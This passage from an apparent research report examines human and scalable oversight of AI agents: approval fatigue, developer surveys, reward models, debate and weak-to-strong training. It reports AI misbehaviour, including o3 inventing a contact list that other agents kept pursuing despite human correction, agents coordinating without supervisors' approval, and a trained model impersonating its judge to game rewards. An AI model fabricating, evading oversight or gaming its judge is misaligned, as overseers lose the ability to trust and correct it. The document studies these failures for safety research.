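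Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

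Creating an empty file or searching a mailbox looks harmless, so someone who approved each action separately would probably have allowed all of this. The people watching had enough time and understood the problem, but they couldn't make their correction last, so neither a throughput gap nor a competence gap explains this failure of control.

The number of pairs of agents that can affect each other grows much faster than the number of agents, because *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

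| Agents | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,200 | 719,400 | 287,280,400 |

If each agent stays equally busy, doubling the number of agents doubles the number of actions to review, but it roughly quadruples the number of pairs of agents. Spending one minute on each of the 719,400 pairs among 1,200 agents would take about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work.

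Most of these possible interactions may never happen, though. If 1,200 agents communicate only with one coordinator, a supervisor has 1,200 links to watch. The companies Reid and colleagues talked to in mid-2026 rarely connected agents on purpose, although coding tools do start helper agents to work on parts of a task. Where several agents worked in sequence, often only one was active at a time.

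But agents don't always communicate only through the channels their designers intended. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another, and that hundreds had coordinated their actions without their supervisors' approval. Shared files can also connect agents that never exchange a message, as the empty file in AI Village did.

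Supervisors can avoid some of this work by checking the combined result. In the login example, a single automated attempt to open the tool from outside the office would reveal the problem without anyone having to compare pairs of changes. But it is hard to know which results to check. Reid and colleagues also note that a group of agents can behave differently each time it starts from the same state, so one successful test is weak evidence, and repeating tests on a large group gets expensive.

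### How many responses does a supervisor need?

Heylighen used Ashby's law to argue for delegation. Under that law, a controller can keep something stable against every disturbance only if it has at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page from Principia Cybernetica Web, explains why. If the controller responds in the same way to two different disturbances, it gets two different results, at most one of which can be right.

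Ashby called the number of possibilities variety, and it is convenient to measure it in bits. The law then becomes

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*

Here *V*(*D*) is the variety of the disturbances, *V*(*R*) the variety of the responses, and *V*(*E*) the variety remaining in the outcome. *K* is buffering, the variety absorbed without any response from the controller. Suppose a server can fail in eight ways (three bits) and its operator has two responses (one bit). Without buffering, at least two bits remain, so at least four outcomes remain possible when she wants only one. If a backup system absorbs two bits, she may be able to keep the outcome constant.

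The law seems to make supervising large groups of agents hopeless. Even if each of 1,200 agents can only work properly or fail, the group has 2^1200 possible states, or 1,200 bits of variety. A supervisor who can only stop all of them or let them all continue has one bit of variety.

This argument assumes that the same response to two disturbances produces two different results, which is often false. A thermostat turns on the heating whether the room is cold because of snow or an open window. *The Law of Requisite Variety* raises a similar objection with the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet copes with a fairly complex environment full of food and poisons.

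A controller has to match only the variety that affects the outcome it protects. A supervisor who wants to keep the customer database intact can stop every agent, no matter which of the 1,200 was about to delete it. But stopping them won't make all 1,200 tasks turn out right, because each failure may need its own correction. Undoing changes is another single response that deals with thousands of different coding mistakes, but it can't make a leaked password secret again, so irreversible actions need separate responses.

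She also has to know when to use them. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* adds this as a separate condition, citing Roger Conant and Ashby's 1970 principle that "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A stop button is little use to someone who can't recognize a dangerous command. More buttons don't make her more competent, and they may make the problem worse by giving her more ways to choose wrongly.

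The complex-systems researcher Yaneer Bar-Yam makes a related claim in *Human Civilization II*, that the behavior of a hierarchical organization as a whole must be less complex than the individual who controls it. He means behavior at the scale of the whole organization, so a thousand agents that each translate one page of a manual are doing something simple as a group, however complicated each translation is. Their behavior as a group would be complex if they instead ran different parts of a company and reacted to one another, and on Bar-Yam's view no single person could then control them from the top.

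The claim is plausible if controlling an organization means deciding everything it does, but less convincing if the person at the top sets goals and limits and leaves the rest to others, as the hospital managers do with their cleaners. Bar-Yam concludes that human organizations are moving away from hierarchical control and that civilization has become more complex than any individual. He adds that being part of civilization protects people from many dangers even though they no longer understand the whole. His argument therefore limits what one person can control but doesn't settle how well many people could share control. Sharing control of AI agents would help only if each supervisor could judge her part and someone watched how the parts combine.

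Neither claim gives a company a number it could use. Nobody knows how to count the disturbances that a group of coding agents might cause. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby’s law of requisite variety*, describes applying the law to human institutions as arguably "more art than science". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, but concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure and that a widening gap doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate.

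### What developers do in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers supervised agents by setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

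The developers rarely watched their agents work, and most never looked closely at the agents' reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers split their work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. Stepping in didn't always help either. One developer found that agents didn't recover once they had gone off track, so it was better to stop them, rewrite the instructions and start over.

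For the final review, developers relied on shortcuts. Some assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan, so they checked the plan instead of the work. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the agent's summary. These shortcuts save time, so they are mostly a response to agents producing work faster than people can review it. But developers also tended to trust the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they were no judge of Go.

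Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common such habits are. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61 percent often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as running risky commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. The share among the other developers was 67 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

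The 61 percent figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because it would include a developer who lets an agent search the web freely but checks everything else. Developers were also somewhat selective, with 36 percent often allowing access to the internet and other outside tools without checking, compared with 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Still, the survey suggests that people who review code carefully don't necessarily take the same care with an agent's actions.

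Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly. Developers working on safety-critical systems were also more lenient than others for six of the seven types of action.

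Volume is part of the explanation, since 69 percent agreed that reading code line by line can't keep up with what agents produce. Only 20 percent said they logged or audited agents' actions, and without a log it is hard to work out afterwards what several agents did together. Half of all respondents both said that agents reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. These figures are self-reported, so they may not match how people behave.

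### What happens when people click "approve"

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If only 3 percent of requests were bad, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 percent.

An experiment by Anthropic offers better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for the company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

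Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start. All the testers were also working in a test environment on software that wasn't theirs, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. And Anthropic published the results to promote its automated check, so it had an interest in making manual approval look bad. Even so, people missed more than 86 percent of commands that should have been easy to recognize, and that rate would still be worrying unless correcting for these problems lowered it a lot.

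Many users have turned off some or all approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy than company policy specifies. It proposes that firms measure how long approvals take and how often people reject or change a request, and that they plant wrong requests to see who notices.

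### Fewer approvals, better attention?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a more favorable view of these habits. New users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic argues that experienced users have moved from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this view, oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters."

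Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People have less reason to step in if the agent makes fewer mistakes.

Users also seem to give more attention to the decisions that matter more. They reject only 3 percent of permission requests but 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. A plan covers many actions at once, so a minute spent reviewing it may be more useful than a minute spent reviewing one command. But developers who check only the plan won't notice if the agent departs from it.

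The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence that experienced users are more attentive than it looks. People who approve each step can refuse the next request instead of interrupting, so some increase would occur even if experienced users were no more attentive. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the same data show that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". In addition, 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, rather than because of any danger. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more skilled or more trusting to begin with than those who quit after ten.

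How often people intervene is also a poor guide to how well the work turns out. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users corrected the agent after about 46 percent of prompts, whether they wrote some of the code themselves or left all of it to the agent. Yet when the agent wrote everything, the code had 0.47 new security flaws per thousand lines, about three times the rate of 0.15 when people and agents shared the work, though the projects may have differed in other ways.

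Wu and colleagues tested more directly whether developers give agents more freedom in some areas so that they can concentrate on risky requests. If so, developers who granted more autonomy should have examined those requests more closely or used more safeguards. Instead, they tended to apply less scrutiny, and there was no sign that they used more safeguards.

The best argument for selective attention is that few actions are irreversible. Anthropic estimates the share at 0.8 percent, from a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on its models. At that rate, eight of the programmer's 1,000 daily permission requests would be for irreversible actions. She could spend five minutes on each and finish in 40 minutes instead of five and a half hours. She would also be less likely to miss a dangerous request in a list of eight than among hundreds of routine ones.

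But Anthropic had Claude classify each action separately, so the classifications don't account for how actions combine. Removing the login page and putting the tool on the internet are both reversible. But if somebody copies the customer data while the tool is online without a login page, reversing both changes won't get it back.

Anthropic is probably right that approving every action is a poor form of oversight, but it has not shown that experienced users interrupt at the right moments. A better test would plant dangerous actions in sessions that run without approvals and count how many of those actions users stop in time. It should also vary the number of agents, because a person can't follow the work of ten agents as closely as the work of one.

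### The Gradient Institute on "oversight saturation"

Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents are too fast and too numerous for their human overseers to examine what they do. Scrutiny then weakens, they write, as reviewers trust the machine too much (automation bias), get tired of making decisions, and may stop engaging with the task. Over time, reviewers can lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly goes wrong.

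Their term covers both a shortage of time and a competence gap caused by lost skills. The gap remains even if the load falls, so it makes sense that they propose several different kinds of control.

| Proposed control | What it could do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap each reviewer's workload, and slow or pause agents when it is exceeded | Keeps the load within capacity | Reviewers may still lack the skill |
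| Let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions | Saves time for the rest | Harmless actions can combine badly |
| Give reviewers tools to search and summarize logs | Speeds up review and helps connect events | The summary may leave out the problem |
| Give reviewers the power to stop agents and undo their actions | Limits the damage | Somebody has to notice in time |
| Plant known failures among the requests | Measures how many reviewers catch | Covers only failures somebody thought of |
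| Reserve some decisions for people | Keeps reviewers in practice | Takes up review time |

The cap is the most important of these for the overload argument. Pausing agents reduces the load directly, so unlike hiring more reviewers, it works however fast output grows. Reid and colleagues suggest deciding when to pause them by tracking how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour, how long she spends on each and how often she overrules the agent. The drawback is that the company's agents sit idle, and a manager under pressure to deliver may be tempted to raise the cap instead.

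They treat complexity as a separate problem, which they call "oversight illegibility". Even if a company logs every action, the reasons for a decision may be scattered across several agents, so a reviewer has to piece them together. They suggest having agents pass on work in a fixed, readable format and giving reviewers a map of how information moves between agents. Companies could also ask reviewers to reconstruct what happened in selected finished jobs and identify where somebody could have stepped in. That would directly test whether people understand the group's behavior, which approval rates can't measure.

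Reid and colleagues offer these controls as options for companies to weigh and don't measure how much each one helps. But one of their proposals would make it easier to choose between the others. They suggest that a company take failures from past work, have people judge each case with enough time and resources, and compare the results with what reviewers catch under their normal load. Pausing some agents should help with failures that reviewers catch when they have an afternoon but miss on an ordinary day. It won't help with failures they miss both times, which require reviewers with different skills or another way to check the work.

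## Scalable oversight: using AI to help people judge AI

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people supervise systems whose work they couldn't judge unaided. Most of the methods are used in training, where people and AI helpers judge a limited number of outputs so that fewer of the system's later outputs are wrong. A method can narrow a competence gap by helping people judge outputs that are too hard for them, or a throughput gap by making a few judgments apply to many outputs, but few methods do both well.

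### Reward models and AI feedback

A reward model learns from human judgments and then scores many more outputs than people could. Usually people see two answers to the same request, A and B, and choose the better one. The model gives the answers scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), and developers adjust it until the scores predict people's choices through the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

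For example, if A scores two points more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 88 percent of the time. Developers then train the main system to produce answers with high scores.

Suppose people compare 30,000 pairs at two minutes each, which takes 1,000 hours. If the reward model then scores ten million answers, that works out to about a third of a second of human time per answer, and scoring another ninety million would require no more human time. This closes the throughput gap during training about as completely as possible, but it doesn't narrow the competence gap. For example, if people can't tell which of two encryption schemes is safer, the reward model learns to predict their guesses.

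AI feedback goes a step further by replacing many human choices between answers with a model's choices. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, such as preferring answers that don't help anyone commit a crime, and an AI model uses the list to compare answers. People also have to check that the model applies the principles as intended, but neither the writing nor the checking needs to grow with output.

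An AI judge may also be more competent in cryptography than the programmer, so it could narrow the competence gap, though she can't easily tell whether it judges well. AI judges can also have a competence gap of their own. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which examined AI solutions to science problems, found that AI judges miss illegitimate shortcuts on problems beyond their own ability.

### Training against an imperfect scorer

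Suppose a reward model gives a high score to one bad answer in a thousand. The reward model looks excellent when tested on a random sample of answers. But training favors whatever scores well, so once the system being trained happens to produce the kind of bad answer that the reward model overrates, it produces more of them. Researchers call this reward hacking. *When does debate help a weak judge?* compares the problem to paying an expert according to how good the work looks to a non-expert, which rewards persuasion as well as quality.

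In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect. They let one "gold-standard" reward model stand in for people, trained other reward models on its labels, and then optimized a system against those imperfect copies. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from scores, the gold-standard score followed the formula

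*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the system's outputs have moved from those it gave before training. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The true score rises to a peak where log *d* = *α*/*β* − 1, then falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The imperfect model's score can keep rising throughout, so developers who watch only that score may see steady progress.

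Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a system directly on people's preferences.

Developers could stop at the peak if they knew where it was. They could check a small sample at intervals to see when quality starts to fall, but only if people can judge the answers. Reward hacking is therefore much easier to manage in a throughput gap than in a competence gap.

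AI judges have the same weakness. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, not for training. The trained model's accuracy rose and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

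An AI judge can read every answer and still provide almost no oversight. The judge in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) at one stage accepted 97 percent of wrong answers that had been cut off before the end.

### AI-written critiques

An AI system can help a human judge by writing a critique that points out possible faults in an output. The person reads both and then decides. This still takes one human judgment per output, but each may be quicker. If critiques cut a half-hour code review to ten minutes, the six programmers from the earlier example could review 72 changes a day instead of 24. At 30 percent annual growth in output, however, that gain would last only about four years.

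Critiques can help more with the competence gap. The programmer can't judge an encryption scheme herself, but if a critic gives her a short program that breaks it, she can run the program and see that the scheme is flawed. If the critic finds nothing, she still can't tell whether the scheme is safe or the critic missed a flaw.

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained AI critics to find faults in AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases. The critics also caught more bugs than people paid to review code. But they sometimes invented bugs, which could mislead reviewers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Teams of people and critics caught about as many bugs as the critics alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so in this task people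 were most useful for rejecting false alarms.

Other kinds of AI help can make people worse at judging the cases that need human judgment. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as factual questions, possible deception by AI systems and plans that might be unsafe. In one condition, people saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5 percent of the time without help and 61.7 percent with it.

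The change was larger on the roughly 1,370 items that Sonnet itself got wrong. Groups without help were right on 36.7 percent of them, and groups that could see Sonnet's suggestions were right on only 20.6 percent. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison was observational, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. Even so, automation bias would produce this pattern, which would barely show in overall accuracy.

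How much AI help adds also depends on how accurate people are without it. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people working without help improved from 75.1 percent accuracy in one round to 82.7 percent in a later one. In the later round, the kind of help that had worked best before no longer made a significant difference. Participants averaged 13 ratings an hour, so even AI-assisted review was slow compared with how fast AI produces text.

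### Breaking hard judgments into easier ones

In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI systems on tasks they can judge, then use those systems to help them judge harder ones. For the encryption scheme, one system might check the algebra, another might search for known attacks, and a third might test the random numbers. The programmer uses their reports to compare schemes, and her comparisons train a reward model for a system that designs encryption. That system could then help with a still harder task.

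At each stage, people make a set of judgments, and a reward model then takes over. The method could therefore address both gaps, but errors may carry over from one stage to the next. If each stage is reliable 95 percent of the time and any failure spoils the result, the result after five stages is reliable only 77 percent of the time.

In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in the same year, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, AI assistants answer them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly, and the person can use that assistant on harder questions. If each question splits into ten, an answer after three rounds draws on up to 1,000 small answers, though the person never sees more than ten at once. Developers can also train a model to do the person's part, so human time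 needn't grow with the number of questions.

This works for competence only if people can divide the question into parts that they or their assistants can answer. People can easily divide the work of counting the faults in a long document, but they may not be able to divide the question of whether an encryption scheme is safe, because an attack can depend on an idea that no list of smaller questions would suggest.

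Shi and colleagues tested an arrangement only loosely related to amplification, because Google's Gemini, not the person, split the task into parts. Gemini answered the parts it was confident about and left the rest to people. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 percent, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. On one dataset, Gemini had already filled in 96 percent of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Dividing work this way can easily leave people with little to do except agree with the AI.

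### Debate: one path through a million endpoints

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which one has won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system that trains by debating copies of itself should learn that honest arguments win.

Suppose a claim depends on two smaller claims, each of those on two more, and so on for 20 levels. The argument then has 2^20, or 1,048,576, endpoints. At one minute each, a judge would need about two years without a break to check them all. In a debate, she needs to check only one. One debater, Alice, defends the claim by splitting it into the two smaller claims. The other, Bob, picks whichever he believes is wrong, and Alice defends that one by splitting it again. After 20 steps, they reach the endpoint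 that the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. There are 82,025 primes between 1 and 1,048,576, but suppose Alice says there are 82,026. Bob asks her for the number in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. They split that half the same way, and after 20 rounds only one number is left. Alice has either called a composite number prime or counted a prime twice. The judge needs only 20 additions and one primality test to find the error.

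The single path is good evidence about the other endpoints because Bob had a strong incentive to lead the judge to any mistake in the argument. If he had chosen the path at random and the argument contained one false endpoint, he would have found it about once in a million debates. Debate therefore works only if the opponent can find the error.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example from code review. One AI system writes a large code change, and another says that a certain function returns the wrong value. They trace their disagreement to one step in the function, which calls a shared software library. The first system cites the documentation to support its claim about how the library behaves, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can check which version the company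 runs without understanding the rest of the change.

Debate saves time on long items and may let people settle questions they lack the skill to settle alone. It can therefore narrow both gaps for an individual item, but someone still has to judge each debate.

### What the theorem proves

Irving and colleagues also proved that debate could, in principle, solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the question, however long the computation takes. For each of these problems, there is a judge that runs in polynomial time such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer.

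The proof uses the fact that any such question has the form of a game:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

In words, does Alice have a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another move, and so on, until the judge *H* says yes to question *q*? Alice picks the moves marked ∃ and Bob those marked ∀. Alice has a winning strategy if the true answer is yes; otherwise, Bob has one. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer only questions in the class P. If one system gives the judge an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can answer questions in NP, the class whose "yes" answers are quick to check. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than either.

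The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also replaces the human judge with an algorithm that never misunderstands a statement, gets tired or falls for rhetoric. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

Later research has relaxed the assumption about computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if a dishonest one uses exponentially many. But these designs require debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce.

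The theory also gives a measure of the judge's work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate a judge has to inspect. Suppose a computation consists of *s* elementary logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, which takes log₂ *s* bits, then its two inputs and its result, for a total of

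log₂ *s* + 3

This comes to 23 bits for about a million steps and 33 for about a billion. So when an item becomes a thousand times as long, an ideal judge has to read only ten more bits. Human judgment takes more than reading bits, but the result answers one part of the overload argument, because it means a longer output need not take proportionally longer to check. The result doesn't help when there are a thousand times as many outputs, each with its own debate.

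### Errors that neither debater can find

The most serious theoretical objection came from experiments with human debaters and judges. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. According to *Debate Update*, BlueDot Narrated's audio version of the text, they had no fix and thought the problem might be an important limit on both debate and amplification.

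Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an argument of 1,000 steps, which holds only if every step is true. Bob knows the claim is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but he can't tell which. If he picks one to challenge, it will probably be true, and he will lose. The judge can't side with Bob whenever he complains of a hidden error, because Bob could make the same complaint about a long argument that is correct.

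In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied with prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither of them can find the error, Alice can't reliably show that any of Bob's probabilities is wrong.

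Suppose Bob gives each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9 percent probability of being true. If the steps are independent, the probability that all are true is about 37 percent, so Bob can doubt the conclusion without objecting strongly to any single step.

This protection has a cost. If he gave each step 99.99 percent instead, the conclusion would have a probability of about 90 percent. A change too small for anyone to judge has turned a doubtful claim into a likely one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such arguments unstable, and their method rejects them even when they are correct. If an honest prover can find a stable argument whose parts are solvable, she can always win. If the prover is dishonest, an honest estimator can win on average with comparable computing effort, whether or not the argument is stable. (Their first proof contained an error, which a revised version of July 2026 corrects.)

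This tradeoff is good for safety, since the method errs by rejecting sound work. But it may add work for reviewers who already have too much to do, because somebody has to find another way to check what the method rejects. A long mathematical proof is a familiar example of an argument that one false step can invalidate.

It is also unclear whether AI systems would learn the strategies in the proof. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes training two copies of a language model with about a billion parameters, one as prover and one as estimator, on questions about long texts. The training didn't produce truthful debates, and the models settled into uninformative habits or exploited each other's weaknesses. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, but the models were so small that a lack of basic ability could explain much of the failure.

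### What debate experiments have found

Many early experiments tested debate by hiding information from the judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked questions about short stories that the judges couldn't read but the AI debaters could quote. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. The judges would presumably have done well if they had read the stories, so their disadvantage resembles a throughput gap. The debaters read the stories for them and picked out the relevant passages.

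*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker AI models in place of human judges and added tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, in which the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability. These tasks come closer to testing a competence gap, and the results were less encouraging. Debate usually beat consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong, but it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

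In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI it oversees grows. They had AI models play four games in which one side tried to evade oversight and the other tried to prevent that. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. They then considered a chain of overseers, in which each model that passes oversees a slightly stronger one. Because every step has to succeed, they multiplied the probabilities of success at each step to get the probability for the whole chain.

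| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system's escape in a role-play | 9.4% |

All four rates fall further as the gap grows. Debate did best because stronger judges chose more accurately, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. These are simple games, and the hidden flaws in the code would often have been obvious to a person, so the percentages don't predict how often real oversight would work. Still, the comparison suggests that how people set up oversight matters a great deal. Even debate's failure rate, near one half, would be far too high for dangerous systems.

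The largest recent experiment with people had encouraging but modest results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge pairs of statements about unfamiliar science and technology. About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words.

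| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one AI arguing for one statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly moved people toward the right answers. But they chose between only two statements, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The percentages in the first row are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would put the margin of error on the 57.6 percent figure at about 10 points either way. People who have read a debate may therefore do only slightly better than guessing. The AI judges were right about most of the answers before the debate, and their results varied by model, although the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

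In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps. A strong model solved programming and logic problems, a second copy of it criticized the solutions, and a weaker model judged them. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did better than when it heard only from the solver, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had little or no advantage, and the judge summarized the objections without checking them.

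Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique gave almost the whole benefit and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. If this also holds for people, a reviewer could save a lot of time by reading an answer and one short objection instead of a long exchange. However, the study's problems had solutions that a program could check, and disputes about less clear-cut work may need more rounds.

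Kenton and colleagues added a critic to the 2026 training experiment in which a Gemini model had learned to impersonate its judge. They trained the same model both to solve problems and to criticize solutions, and rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable much longer and accuracy didn't collapse.

| Training method | Best accuracy on held-out problems |
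|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program that knows the correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain of two percentage points closes about 45 percent of the gap to training with correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers who don't know the answers can't tell when to stop training. In a further test with a weaker judge, letting the solver reply to the critic also helped.

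The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. Against the weaker judge, it invented quotations and used capital letters. The researchers think debate training without such limits probably leads to this kind of manipulation by default. A word limit also keeps an honest critic from explaining a subtle error, and it is unclear whether 150 words would be enough to describe a serious flaw in an encryption scheme.

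### Weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, developers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's answers and hope that the model outperforms the supervisor. They do not try to make the supervisor a better judge. The method could work if the strong model already has the relevant knowledge and the supervisor's mistakes are irregular, because the general pattern is then easier to learn than each mistake. If the supervisor makes the same mistake every time, the strong model is likely to learn it.

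Researchers measure the result by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. The PGR is 0.5 if the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent.

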